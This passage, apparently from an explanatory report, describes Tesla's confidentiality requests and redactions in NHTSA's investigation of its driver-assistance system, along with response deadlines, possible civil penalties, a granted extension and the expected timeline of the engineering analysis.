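Outsiders can check little of what Tesla has told the regulator. When Tesla sent its first answers in December 2024, it asked NHTSA to keep the marked information secret permanently (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2024). It argued that competitors could use the information to improve their technology, and that people with bad intentions could use it to damage Tesla's brand. The first argument is credible for software and training data, but weaker for basic results such as how many seconds before each crash the alert came. Those results would help the public judge the system but would be of limited use to a competitor.

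A later answer is entirely confidential, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that no public version exists. Electrek reported in August 2026 that Tesla also blacks out parts of nearly all its crash reports, including the description of the crash, the software version, and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area. Without the software version, a reader can't tell whether the car had the updated monitor.

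Tesla's answers to the July 2026 letter were due on 12 August. If it fails to answer fully, it could face civil penalties of up to $27,874 a day, capped at about $139 million. A week before the deadline, Tesla asked for more time on eight of the 24 requests. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for those eight to 23 September. The eight include the requests about photon counting, "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes, the driver alerts and the changes to reduce false slowdowns. The answers on detection delays, the change from red to yellow, and the monitor's thresholds and error counts were still due on 12 August.

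The extension is the latest known step in NHTSA's documents. Digital Trends still described the engineering analysis as open in its article on the October crash. According to Electrek, NHTSA typically completes such an analysis within 18 months, so this one would finish by September 2027. The agency can then close the case or seek a recall.
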